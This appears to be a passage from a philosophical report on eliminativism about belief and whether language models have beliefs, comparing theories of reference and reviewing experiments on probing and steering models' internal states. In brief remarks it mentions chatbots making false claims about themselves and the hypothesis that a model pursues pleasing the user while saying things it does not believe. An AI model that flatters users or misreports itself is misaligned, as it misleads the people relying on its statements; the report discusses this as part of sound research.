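Egan first considers theories that treat the mind as a kind of computer. She argues that these theories describe mental processes mathematically, and that psychologists then need content to explain why a given process counts as, say, seeing how far away something is. Stich answers that this may not be the everyday notion of content. He returns to Mrs T, the patient whose memory loss affects whether we would ordinarily say she believes that McKinley was assassinated. The memory loss would have little effect on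 which features of the world her visual system tracks, so a psychologist could describe the content of her visual states just as before. Cummins similarly argues that the kind of representation these theories need is very different from the kind we ordinarily attribute to people.

But Egan also says that other branches of psychology use beliefs and desires in something like the everyday sense. Stich concedes this, though he thinks her examples are not the best ones and adds others, including research on the mental shortcuts that lead people to mistaken judgements. In 1983 he assumed that all serious psychology would gradually turn into computational theories. He now says that this has not happened and that he sees no reason to expect it. His own work had also changed. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the models of the mind he developed with colleagues contain "belief-boxes"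 and "desire-boxes".

Stich cautions that philosophers have studied the structure of computational theories closely but have paid little attention to how explanations work in social and developmental psychology. A closer look might show that these sciences also use a special notion of content, though he thinks this unlikely.

If everyday descriptions of belief are as vague as Stich argued in 1983, it is still puzzling how this research can succeed. People may even give the same description of states in Einstein's head and in a dog's. Stich finds a possible solution in the work of Peter Godfrey-Smith, who points out that scientists often study a simple imaginary system that resembles the real one in some respects. They can learn a lot from it without specifying those respects exactly. If psychologists use descriptions of belief in this way, the vagueness may even help them. Stich also worries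 that his 1983 account may be wrong, since it relied on his own intuitions and those of a few colleagues and students. If it is wrong, there may be no puzzle.

### From useful science to existence

The success of this research is some evidence that beliefs exist. If the best explanation of what people do mentions their beliefs, that is a reason to think they have beliefs, and the reason does not depend on a theory of reference. Physicists came to accept atoms in much the same way. Talk of atoms was useful because there are atoms, although Mach thought it was merely useful.

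Success does not prove that a theory is true, however, as the caloric theory shows. If Godfrey-Smith's idea explains why the research works, the research is also weaker evidence that beliefs exist. Physicists treat planets as points without size, and economists imagine perfectly rational consumers. Both models are useful, although planets exist and perfectly rational consumers do not. A model in which people have beliefs could likewise be useful whether or not real people have anything that closely matches them.

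Psychologists and ordinary people may not mean the same thing by "belief". Moore says that psychologists use a notion that philosophers have extracted from everyday talk and tidied up. If the tidied notion leaves out the assumptions that eliminativists attack, the success of research that uses it does not show that those assumptions are true. That success also does not show whether the states the notion describes are what people have been calling beliefs, because it does not establish what people mean by the word.

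The kind of research that Stich cites usually does not require the most disputed assumption, that the brain stores each belief separately. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who cared deeply about social justice. Most participants judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype. That could be true even if the brain spreads all beliefs across one network, as in the model that Ramsey, Stich and Garon built.

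So the experiment supports the claim that people believe things about Linda more strongly than the claim that their heads contain separate items called beliefs. An eliminativist can object that the experimenters observed only people's answers, and that a later theory may explain those answers without mentioning beliefs. That could happen, but the objection is weak until someone produces a theory that explains the answers at least as well as one that mentions them.

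## What the two theories imply about language models

Psychologists infer what people believe largely from their answers to questions, and language models now answer questions too. A language model is a large neural network that developers train first to predict how a text continues and then to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. When a chatbot answers that the capital of France is Paris, many users would say that it believes or knows this. Others reply that it merely predicts words. The two sides may agree about how the chatbot works and still disagree about whether the word "belief" applies to anything in it.

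### Three questions about models and belief

Debates about whether language models have beliefs often mix up three questions:

1. Are there any beliefs at all?
2. Does our word "belief" apply to any states of a language model?
3. Do the words that a model produces refer to anything?

Someone who thinks that people have beliefs but chatbots do not is answering the second question. That person is no more an eliminativist than someone who thinks that trees have no beliefs. If nothing has beliefs, chatbots have none either, but this follows from eliminativism and not from anything specific to chatbots.

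The third question is also separate. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe a person who can pronounce French sentences but knows no French. This person has beliefs whether or not the sentences mean anything when they say them. Conversely, some philosophers suggest that a model's sentences could be meaningful because the model is part of our linguistic community, even if it has no beliefs.

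Causal theories come up in two debates. Some critics say that a model can't represent cats because it was trained only on text about them, and Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats caused that text. That exchange is about what a model's states represent, whereas the causal-historical theory matters here as an account of what our word "belief" refers to.

### A description that a machine could fit

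On the description theory, we can find out whether a model has beliefs in three steps:

1. List the assumptions that people make about beliefs.
2. Decide how much each assumption matters and how close the fit has to be.
3. Check whether any state of the model fits that closely.

None of these steps requires the model to resemble a human brain. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, imagines an alien whose insides differ from ours as much as possible. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils in horror, would buy a pair only as a joke and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He suggests that most of us would naturally say it believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. The description theory also implies that the alien has this belief if our assumptions about belief concern only what believers perceive, infer, feel and do.

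Lewis's definition needs an adjustment to allow for this. It makes "belief" refer to the one thing that fills a certain role, but a brain state might fill that role in people while a pattern of activity in computer chips fills it in a model. Lewis faced the same difficulty with pain in imaginary Martians, and he solved it by letting what fills the role vary from one kind of creature to another. "Belief" could then apply to one sort of state in people and another in machines.

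Some machines seem to fit the everyday description quite well. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, which combine a language model with a program that stores observations, goals and plans as English sentences. When the agent has to decide what to do, the program passes the relevant sentences back to the model. In 2023, Park and colleagues put such agents in a simulated village called Smallville. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

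The table applies the six assumptions from the earlier example to an ordinary chatbot and to an agent of this kind.

| Assumption about beliefs | Chatbot | Agent with written memories |
|---|---|---|
| Perception produces them | Only if taking in text or images counts as perception | Yes, if reading a description of its surroundings counts |
| Together with desires, they produce action | Disputed | More plausible, as with the party |
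| They can be true or false | Yes, on several leading theories of representation | Yes, since they are sentences |
| People can usually report them | Often, though chatbots also make false claims about themselves | Usually, since they are in English |
| They are separate states that act as causes one at a time | Doubtful, if each connection helps to store many facts | Yes, at least as far as storage goes |
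| People can usually tell which belief led them to act | Unclear | Unclear |

The assumption about action is the hardest for a chatbot to meet. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it does not believe. They find agents that write software more impressive, because these agents divide a task into parts, test their work and change their plans when something fails. But users set the agents' goals, and many agents start each session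 with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

On either set of weights in the earlier example, an agent that satisfied every assumption except the last would score 90, more than the best candidate for human belief. So if Ramsey, Stich and Garon are right about human memory, and separate causation matters most, a machine could have beliefs even though no human does. Lycan defines eliminativism as a claim about humans and animals, so it could be true even if machines had beliefs.

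Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not draw this conclusion, but they remark that the agents' language of thought is English. A programmer can delete one sentence from an agent's memory and leave the rest alone, just as one can delete a node from a semantic network. The comparison is imperfect because the language model processes all the retrieved sentences together, so there might still be no clear answer about which of them led to a particular action.

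Adding more assumptions to the list could change the result. Lewis defined all the mental terms together, including "pain", and a system with no pains or sensations fits only part of that larger theory. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) gives a reason to think the part about belief can apply without the rest. He imagines aliens with industry, art and complex social lives, but nothing like our hunger, nausea or pain. We would need new words for much of their psychology, but he finds it hard to see how we could interpret them at all without attributing beliefs and desires to them.

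Consciousness is harder to leave out. For Schwitzgebel, believing something includes being disposed to have certain experiences, such as surprise when it turns out to be false. If people treat this disposition as essential, a model without experiences has no beliefs, however well it fits the rest of the description.

Papineau's idea of unsettled assumptions may apply to language models. Until recently, everything that could hold a conversation was a living, conscious human being, so speakers had no reason to decide whether a believer has to be alive or conscious. If past usage leaves this open, it may be indeterminate whether models have beliefs, even if people definitely do. Goldstein and Levinstein mention, but do not pursue, the possibility that there is no determinate fact about how our concepts apply to such unfamiliar systems.

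### Which kind the human samples belong to

People were talking about beliefs long before language models existed. On the causal-historical theory, the samples for "belief" were therefore states of human beings and perhaps of animals, since people also say that a dog thinks its owner is at the door. To find out whether a model has beliefs, we have to discover what kind those states belong to and then check whether the model has states of that kind.

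A chatbot could give every answer that a believer would give without having any beliefs, just as a liquid can look and taste like water without being water. The table shows what follows from three views about which kind the samples belong to.

| Kind to which the samples belong | Person | Dog | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state of human neural architecture | Has beliefs | Has none, unless its brain shares the relevant architecture | Has none |
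| An information-bearing state of a sentient being | Has beliefs | Has beliefs, if dogs are sentient | Has beliefs only if it is sentient |
| Any information-bearing state that guides behaviour | Has beliefs | Has beliefs | Has beliefs, if such states guide its output |

A person has beliefs in every row because the samples used to fix the reference of "belief" were human states. The other verdicts depend on how broad a kind the word refers to, which is the qua problem again.

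If dogs were among the samples, a kind specific to human brains would be too narrow, and so would a kind that consists of the peculiarities of human psychology. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that people acquire beliefs automatically, that beliefs grow stronger with repetition and that evidence against them feels unpleasant. Shevlin thinks that models are unlikely to meet these conditions, but he points out that the right kind may depend on what we are trying to explain. Vertebrate eyes detect light with one type of cell, while insect and mollusc eyes use a quite different type. The vertebrate type is essential to an account of vertebrate vision but not of animal vision in general. Similarly, a scientist could study the kind behind human beliefs, or look for a more general kind that people and models share.

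The causal-historical theory limits this freedom. Scientists may study whichever kind they like, but their current interests do not determine what people have been calling "belief" all along. If the word already refers to the narrower kind, a scientist who finds a more general one has found something that resembles belief in some respects.

If beliefs are states of sentient beings, meaning beings capable of conscious experience, we may not be able to tell whether models have them, because there is no generally accepted test for whether a machine is sentient. The phrase "information-bearing state of a sentient being" also may not describe a natural kind. If exactly the same sort of state can occur in non-sentient systems, the phrase no more picks out a natural kind than "water in a blue jug" does. Defenders of this view have to show that sentience affects the state itself, for example by changing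 how it guides behaviour.

The widest kind includes much besides language models, such as chess computers, which have states that carry information about the board and guide their moves. Shevlin replies that a kind that covers both people and chess computers would explain very little. A language model's states, by contrast, concern nearly every subject that people can write about, and the model can combine them to reach new conclusions. This suggests an intermediate kind, made up of states that carry information and that a system can combine across many subjects. On this proposal, people would have beliefs and many models probably would too, but it is less clear that dogs would.

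### How a defence of human belief can exclude models

Suppose folk psychology is badly wrong about people, but engineers build an agent that works just as folk psychology describes. On the description theory, the agent has beliefs and people do not. On the causal-historical theory, people have beliefs, but the agent does not unless its states are of the same kind as theirs.

On the causal-historical theory, fitting folk psychology is not what makes a state a belief. Humans can therefore have beliefs even if folk psychology is largely false, and a language model that behaves as folk psychology predicts may still have none. Someone who uses Lycan's argument to defend human beliefs, then says that chatbots have beliefs because they behave as folk psychology predicts, has changed theories. To be consistent, they would need to argue that the chatbot's states and ours belong to the same kind. The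 chatbot's behaviour could be evidence for that, but it would not be enough by itself.

### When a model lacks some feature of human belief

Many arguments against beliefs in models have this form:

1. Beliefs have feature X.
2. No state of a language model has feature X.
3. So language models have no beliefs.

The feature X might be consciousness, a connection with a body, stability over time or an emotional response to contrary evidence. The argument is valid if premise 1 means that nothing can be a belief without X. But the evidence for premise 1 is often only that human beliefs have X, or that people think they do. So this argument, like the eliminativist's, needs a further premise connecting X with what "belief" refers to.

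The two theories of reference require different premises about X. On the description theory, X has to be so important to the description that nothing without X fits it closely enough. One could test this by asking speakers what they would say about a believer without X. On the causal-historical theory, X has to be part of the nature of the kind, which one would find out by studying people and animals. Showing that every known sample has X would not be enough. Every sample of water that people had named came from Earth, but coming from Earth is not part of what makes something water.

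In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call a closely related difficulty the specificity problem. On a very detailed theory of belief, discomfort at contrary evidence could be part of belief, and a system without it would have no beliefs, while on a very undemanding theory, a chess computer has beliefs. Before critics can cite a difference between people and models as an objection to models having beliefs, they have to say which features of human belief are essential to it and which only accompany it.

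Some arguments supply the missing premise. The philosopher Grace Helton holds that a person believes something only if they ought to give it up given strong contrary evidence, and that nobody ought to do what they can't do. It follows that a state that its holder can't revise in this way is not a belief. One could argue that language models therefore lack beliefs, because their connection strengths stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models still adjust to new information within a conversation. The argument from fixed connection strengths is better than one that only lists differences, because a critic can see which premise to dispute.

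Critics also object that a model is only predicting the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that predicting a word can itself require reasoning. A model that has to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" faces a small problem in logic. They reply similarly to the claim that models only multiply large tables of numbers. Neuroscientists can describe human behaviour without mentioning beliefs, but most people do not conclude from this that humans have none.

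These replies show that an account of a model's training or underlying arithmetic does not automatically rule out belief, though it may still be relevant. Shevlin points out that a system trained on human writing will talk about its thoughts and feelings whether or not it has any. A chatbot's statement that it believes something is therefore weaker evidence of belief than the same statement from a person. In one test he describes, a model in charge of a vending machine said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

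### Which premise each view relies on

Most recent writers on belief in language models do not discuss theories of reference, so the comparisons in this section are this report's own. But these writers' arguments often need a premise that one of the two theories could supply.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find that most of the main philosophical theories of belief imply that language agents have beliefs. One of these theories is Lewis's functionalism, which is his description theory applied to mental terms. Engineers designed the sentences in an agent's memory to work the way beliefs and desires work in folk psychology, so Lewis's theory implies fairly directly that the agents have both.

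Another theory, psychofunctionalism, takes the role of belief from a scientific account of how human minds work. Since agents differ so much from people internally, they may not have beliefs on this theory. Psychofunctionalism is compatible with various views about reference, but it fits naturally with the causal-historical theory, because it lets scientists discover what the human samples of belief have in common.

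Critics call psychofunctionalism chauvinistic because it could deny beliefs to a creature just for being built differently. The complaint is weaker if the causal-historical theory is right, because "belief" would then work like "water", and it isn't chauvinistic to deny that a liquid with a different molecular structure is water. A narrow meaning of "belief" would not be unfair to machines, though "belief" might then be the wrong word to use in deciding how to treat them.

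Grzankowski and colleagues note that many users attribute beliefs to chatbots, as do researchers, some of whom have studied which moral beliefs models encode. They treat this usage as evidence about what our mental terms mean, though other considerations could outweigh it. They compare "belief" to "plant". Botanists recognise several natural kinds that could correspond to "plant", and the kind that includes all green plants fits ordinary usage better than its narrower subgroups, which would leave out many things people call plants. Similarly, people's readiness to apply "belief" to models could be a reason to look for a kind that includes models.

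The same example also shows the limits of this argument. People used to call kelp a plant, but biologists concluded that it is not one. On the causal-historical theory, people could likewise be wrong to say that chatbots have beliefs, and counting chatbots among the samples from the start would assume what is in dispute. Usage is better evidence on the description theory, because it helps show which assumptions people treat as essential to belief. Someone who knows that a chatbot has no brain but still sincerely says that it believes something probably does not treat having a brain as essential.

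Grzankowski and colleagues also describe a minimal kind of state they call F-belief, after Jerry Fodor. An F-belief is an inner state that represents something as being the case and has roughly the causal role that folk psychology gives to belief. They argue that a model with such states has something real and mental, even if human belief involves more. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that F-beliefs are beliefs in the ordinary sense, just as a liquid can belong to a real chemical kind without being water. They recommend that people who apply the word "belief" to models make clear that they mean it in this undemanding sense.

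They add that if every attribution of a mind to a model were mistaken, it might be right to give up the folk concept altogether. That would be a much larger step, because people could be wrong to attribute minds to chatbots and still be right to attribute them to each other. When biologists found that kelp is not a plant, they did not conclude that there are no plants.

Shevlin distinguishes deep concepts, which require a particular inner mechanism, from shallow ones, which do not. For example, "fly" is shallower than "swim", because English speakers say that aeroplanes and rockets fly, though not as birds do, but don't say that submarines swim. He takes nausea to be deep and belief to be relatively shallow, because people attribute beliefs on the basis of long-term patterns of behaviour. A shallow concept suits a description theory limited to such patterns, whereas scientists have more to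 discover about the samples if the concept is deep. He largely accepts the objection that this is a fact about words, from which an engineer would learn nothing new about the machine. But he thinks it still matters to a user who asks whether an AI companion understands them, and who would not be satisfied with a technical report.

He also suggests that we stop demanding a yes-or-no answer. Some patients with brain damage or mental illness say that an impostor has replaced a close relative, yet they don't work out who did it or why. Philosophers disagree about whether these patients believe what they say. Shevlin proposes rating states along several dimensions, such as how they respond to evidence, how widely the system uses them in reasoning and how much emotion they carry. Papineau's ranking of assumptions is similar in that it sets no cutoff. Two people could then agree on how a model's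 states compare with ours and disagree about little except whether to use the word "belief" for them.

Posłajko thinks that the conditions for applying the word "belief" are superficial, but that people also tend to assume that a stored inner state lies behind what someone says and does. He thinks only this further assumption is mistaken, so he would correct the folk view and keep the word. On this view, a chatbot could have beliefs if it met the superficial conditions, but it would be a mistake to infer that it must contain a separate stored state for each one.

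### Setting the question aside

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers the term "quasi-belief" to researchers who need to describe what a model takes to be true without first settling what "belief" refers to. A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if we can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it is raining. Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett, think that being interpretable in this way is roughly all there is to believing something. Chalmers uses this condition only to define a new term, so he does not need a premise about what "belief" refers to.

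The term "quasi-belief" also leaves open whether people have beliefs. An eliminativist could accept that people have quasi-beliefs, since others can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs. For the same reason, we can infer that a model has beliefs from its quasi-beliefs only if interpretationism is true of belief.

In a related proposal, Chalmers (2025, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*) asks researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems to record what a system represents as true and what it aims at. The categories would be broad enough to include a thermostat that registers 60 degrees and aims at 70. He agrees with the Churchlands that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms, and suggests that researchers may need more precise ones. They could develop these for machines without deciding whether anyone has beliefs.

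### Whether talk about models could change what "belief" refers to

Schwitzgebel expects habit to settle the practical question. He introduces "belief\*" for a state like belief that need not involve consciousness. A model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it reliably gives that answer when asked, relies on it when answering other questions, rarely contradicts it and draws the obvious conclusions from it. These dispositions must also be fairly stable unless the model receives contrary evidence. When he tried chatbots in early 2025, he thought they met these conditions for common knowledge but not for many other things, such as which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Models have improved a great deal since, so those failures are poor evidence about current models.

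Schwitzgebel then imagines a robot that assists nurses. Someone moves a patient's pills while the robot is away, and when it returns it goes to the old drawer and asks whether anyone has moved them. The easiest way to explain this is to say that the robot believed the pills were still there. Careful speakers might say "believed\*", but the asterisk is awkward to pronounce, and Schwitzgebel expects them to drop it until the wider use seems to be the word's literal meaning. Whether the robot really believes anything would then seem like a philosopher's quibble. He does not think this has happened yet. He says that, as we now use the word, a system without experiences is at best a borderline believer.

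Both theories of reference allow for such a change but explain it differently. On the description theory, it would happen if people stopped treating consciousness as important to belief and the word took its meaning from what they then assumed. On Devitt's version of the causal-historical theory, it would happen through new groundings. If enough people say that the robot in front of them believes something, the word could come to refer to a kind that includes the robot's states, just as "Madagascar" came to refer to the island.

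This probably requires people to mean what they say. Film audiences talk about what a character believes without supposing that the character has a mind, and this has not changed what "belief" refers to. Shevlin calls such talk ironic and notes that it is often hard to tell whether chatbot users are speaking ironically. Some clearly are not. He cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious. The survey asked about consciousness, not belief, but it suggests that many people are sincere when they talk about chatbots' minds.

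Schwitzgebel also argues that a wider word would be more useful. Suppose your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Your friend Jordan acts, thinks and feels just as she does but has a different inner architecture, and so only "schmelieves" it. You would want a word for what they have in common, especially for new acquaintances whose inner architecture you don't know. Schwitzgebel concludes that what Trina and Jordan share is what we meant by "believe" all along, or should have meant.

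His example supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Cooks might find it useful to have one word for water and any liquid that behaves like it in a saucepan, but that would not show that "water" already has that meaning. The example also assumes that Jordan has the same experiences as Trina, so it does not show that we need a word that covers systems with no experiences.

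If the meaning of "belief" does widen, people will be able to say truly that models have beliefs, but this will not show that those who denied it earlier were wrong. Having a belief in the wider sense might require only a stable pattern of behaviour, which people show even if their brains don't store beliefs as separate items. "There are no beliefs" would then be false in the new sense, whether or not it was true in the old one.

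An argument can also go wrong by using "belief" in both senses. Someone might reason that models have beliefs, that only conscious beings have beliefs, and that models are therefore conscious. If the first premise is true only in the new sense and the second only in the old sense, the conclusion does not follow.

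## What experiments on language models can show

Anyone who argues that a language model has beliefs must show that it fits enough of the folk description of belief or, on the causal-historical theory, that some of its states belong to the same kind as human beliefs. Several experiments from 2026 bear on the first claim, but evidence for the second is much harder to get.

### Predicting decisions from one number

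Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether an observer can predict a model's decisions by crediting it with a degree of belief. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on up to 500 cases in each of three areas:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a short medical profile;
- whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, given the game so far;
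- whether one condition in a social science experiment produced a higher average result than another.

They put sixteen separate questions to the model about each case. Three asked how likely the event was. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and twelve of these came in three wordings with equivalent stakes. For example, one prompt told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another said that missing a case was four times as costly as a needless test. A third offered a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease and r is the number of points to be won, the bet is worth taking when

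p × r > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1 / (r + 1)

With r = 4, the threshold is again 20%. A model that has a steady degree of belief and follows instructions should therefore answer all three questions the same way.

Smolin and Wilder did not treat any single answer as the belief. They supposed that one hidden number, z, lies behind all sixteen answers about a case. For each decision they used a simple equation:

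log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The values of α and β depend only on the question, and z depends only on the case. Since β must be positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. The researchers fitted the equation to some of the cases. For new cases, they estimated z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood.

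For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, which often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than they required for an equivalent decision worded differently. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone predicted the other answers over 90% as well as the answers to all the remaining questions did.

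These results support the claim that capable models satisfy some of the folk descriptions. People assume that beliefs and desires together produce action, and that believers can usually report their beliefs. Here the prompts supplied the aim, and a degree of belief that the model could report predicted its choices. The results provide little evidence about whether beliefs are separate inner states, because Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the answers without looking inside the models. Similarly, a body's temperature predicts much of its behavior, although the body contains no caloric.

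In a further experiment, two of the models reasoned about each case five times and gave five answers after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning the answers followed. If these models have beliefs, some of those beliefs form during a conversation and may not carry over to the next.

Smolin and Wilder leave open whether any of this is belief. They say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny it, and that whatever plays the role of belief in a model may work quite differently in people. This difference may matter little for the first premise, since many of the folk descriptions concern what beliefs do, which researchers can check by observing a system's behaviour. It could matter a great deal for the second premise, because different mechanisms can produce the same choices.

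### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Yet the sentence could easily be true, since it often rains without a person knowing. Someone else can say "It is raining, but she doesn't believe that it is" without absurdity, and she can say "It was raining last week, but I didn't believe that it was." The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. Someone who says Moore's sentence therefore presents themselves as believing that it is raining, then denies believing it.

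In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise the absurdity of Moore's sentences. They gave twelve models 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", with three endings: "but that's okay" (an ordinary sentence), "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence) and "but it isn't" (a contradiction). The models had to say whether the speaker made sense. Overall, they accepted the ordinary sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is also how people rank them.

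Paraphrases gave similar results, so the models were not just recognising a familiar string of words. Their answers also depended on what Robin was doing. In one version, Robin reads the first half aloud from a worksheet and then adds "but I don't believe that", which is a sensible thing to say. This version raised acceptance of Moore's sentences by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not. Acceptance of the ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points respectively.

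The researchers then investigated how the models reached these verdicts. They asked each model what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, which situations she might be in if she said a given sentence. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but cannot shake the feeling that it is unsafe. Most models judged that she would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that." But when given that sentence, many of the same models judged that she might well be in that situation. Letting the models reason made such mismatches more common.

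When the models wrote out their reasoning about Moore's sentences without context, they rejected the sentence in about 70% of the texts by citing a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief. Many of the texts mentioned Moore by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, and do not work out what a speaker must believe. They acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not show what produced its answer.

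This experiment is weaker evidence that the models have beliefs than it may appear. The questions were about Robin's beliefs, so the answers show how well the models apply the concept of belief. A system without beliefs could still correctly answer questions about what believers can sensibly say. The results support the first premise only if understanding belief is part of the folk description of a believer. A more direct test would check whether a model avoids such sentences in its own statements.

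The experiment does not establish the second premise either. The models rank the sentences as people do, but they may be recalling a rule. On the other hand, the human studies that Zheng and colleagues drew on asked only whether such sentences make sense or are acceptable. Nobody in those studies took the tests about Robin's situation, and perhaps people would be inconsistent too.

### Changing an inner state

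Researchers can also look for beliefs inside a model, commonly by training a simple program, called a probe, to read information from the model's internal activity. But a probe may find information that the model never uses. Chalmers therefore thinks researchers have a stronger case if they also change the activity and see what happens. In his example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and found activity that indicated which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed the activity for one square from black to white, the network made moves that suited a white tile there.

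In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues did something similar with conflicting answers to a question. For example, they told a model that the capital of France is New York and then asked it for the capital. While the model reasoned, they copied parts of its internal activity into a separate run of the same model and had that run describe what the activity was about. If the description often mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as the dominant answer.

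Gemma 3 27B favoured a false answer more strongly when the prompt attributed it to a more reliable source. On a scale where positive scores favour the true answer, the model's median score was 0.45 when the prompt contained only the question. The score fell to −0.22 when the prompt attributed the false answer to an anonymous Reddit post, and to −0.40 for a reliable source such as an encyclopedia.

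The researchers then took activity that represented the answer the model had not chosen and added it back in while the model reasoned. They measured whether the model's preference between the two answers moved in the intended direction, which would happen about half the time if the change had no systematic effect. They also used a second task, working out what a pronoun referred to.

| Task | Answer that the researchers strengthened | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
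|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The true answer | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Facts | The false answer from the prompt | 85.4% | 75.5% |
| Pronouns | The plausible reading | 73.5% | 71.4% |
| Pronouns | The implausible reading | 67.3% | 82.6% |

These figures count any shift in the right direction, however small, not just changed answers. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report that the method can also change the final answer, even when the written reasoning stays the same. They report no similar effect from random noise or unrelated activity.

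This is better evidence for the first premise than behaviour alone, because it identifies an inner state that responds to what the model reads and affects what it answers. But it is less clear that the state is a belief. The method detects whether the activity is about Paris, and a model can represent Paris without representing it as the capital of France. Chalmers makes a similar point about safety, that finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active does not reveal whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that a model need not hold a belief, in their sense, to be true. People do hold their ordinary beliefs to be true, so the study supports the claim that models have states that play part of the role of belief.

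The study also does not show that the states are separate in the way Ramsey, Stich and Garon had in mind. To show that, researchers would have to change one belief and check that related answers changed while unrelated ones did not. Chalmers describes an earlier attempt by Meng and colleagues, who edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's output then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but its completion of "Rome has a tower called" did not mention the Eiffel Tower.

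### What it would take to show a shared kind

On the causal-historical theory, none of these results is enough, because none of them compares the model's states with the states behind human belief. Such a comparison would have at least three parts:

1. Psychologists and neuroscientists would have to find out what the human states have in common, if anything.
2. Researchers would have to give people and models the same tasks, including tasks that people tend to get wrong.
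3. They would have to find out whether similar inner processes produce the similar results, ideally by intervening on them.

How close the match has to be depends on how wide a kind "belief" refers to.

The first part is the main obstacle, since the dispute about eliminativism is partly about what those human states are. Most existing comparisons address only the second part. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compared how people's ratings of headlines shifted in an experiment with the shifts that models produced when standing in for them, and found a correlation of 0.86 for GPT 5.2. By contrast, *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that people and models largely disagreed about which social media comments were convincing. In both cases the models were simulating people, and a model might convincingly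 simulate someone changing their mind without changing any belief of its own.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), which compares how people and models choose between consumer products, warns that similar behaviour does not imply a shared mechanism, but adds that different behaviour does imply different mechanisms. The second claim is too strong if it means that the underlying states must be of different kinds, because two people with different memories often make different choices even though both have beliefs.

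When language models and people make the same mistakes, that can be better evidence that they use similar processes than when both get the right answer, because fewer processes lead to the same mistake. But models learn from human writing, so they may pick up human mistakes without the processes that cause them in people.

Research on inner structure could help with the third part. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six models long strings of letters generated by random processes with hidden states. An ideal observer would track how probable each hidden state was, given the letters so far. The researchers could read these probabilities from the models' activity with high accuracy, and replacing them with unrelated ones made the models' predictions much worse. They call the probabilities "belief states", a technical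 term that leaves open whether they are beliefs. But the theory makes an exact prediction about inner structure, and scientists could look for the same structure in people learning such sequences.

Models' states may also be too varied to form one kind. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that whatever understanding models have is spread across "a motley mix of mechanisms". Human understanding might be spread across varied mechanisms too.

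### Two ways to read a negative result

Some experiments have found that a model's behaviour can fail to match what it represents. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three models play simple games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. A probe could estimate the strategy from a model's internal activity more accurately than the model could describe it. In about 95% of games, the model would have done better by acting on the probe's estimate. When the researchers changed the activity to represent a different strategy, the model's play moved towards the expected play in about 70% of trials. In a poker game, the same method did no better than chance for one of the models.

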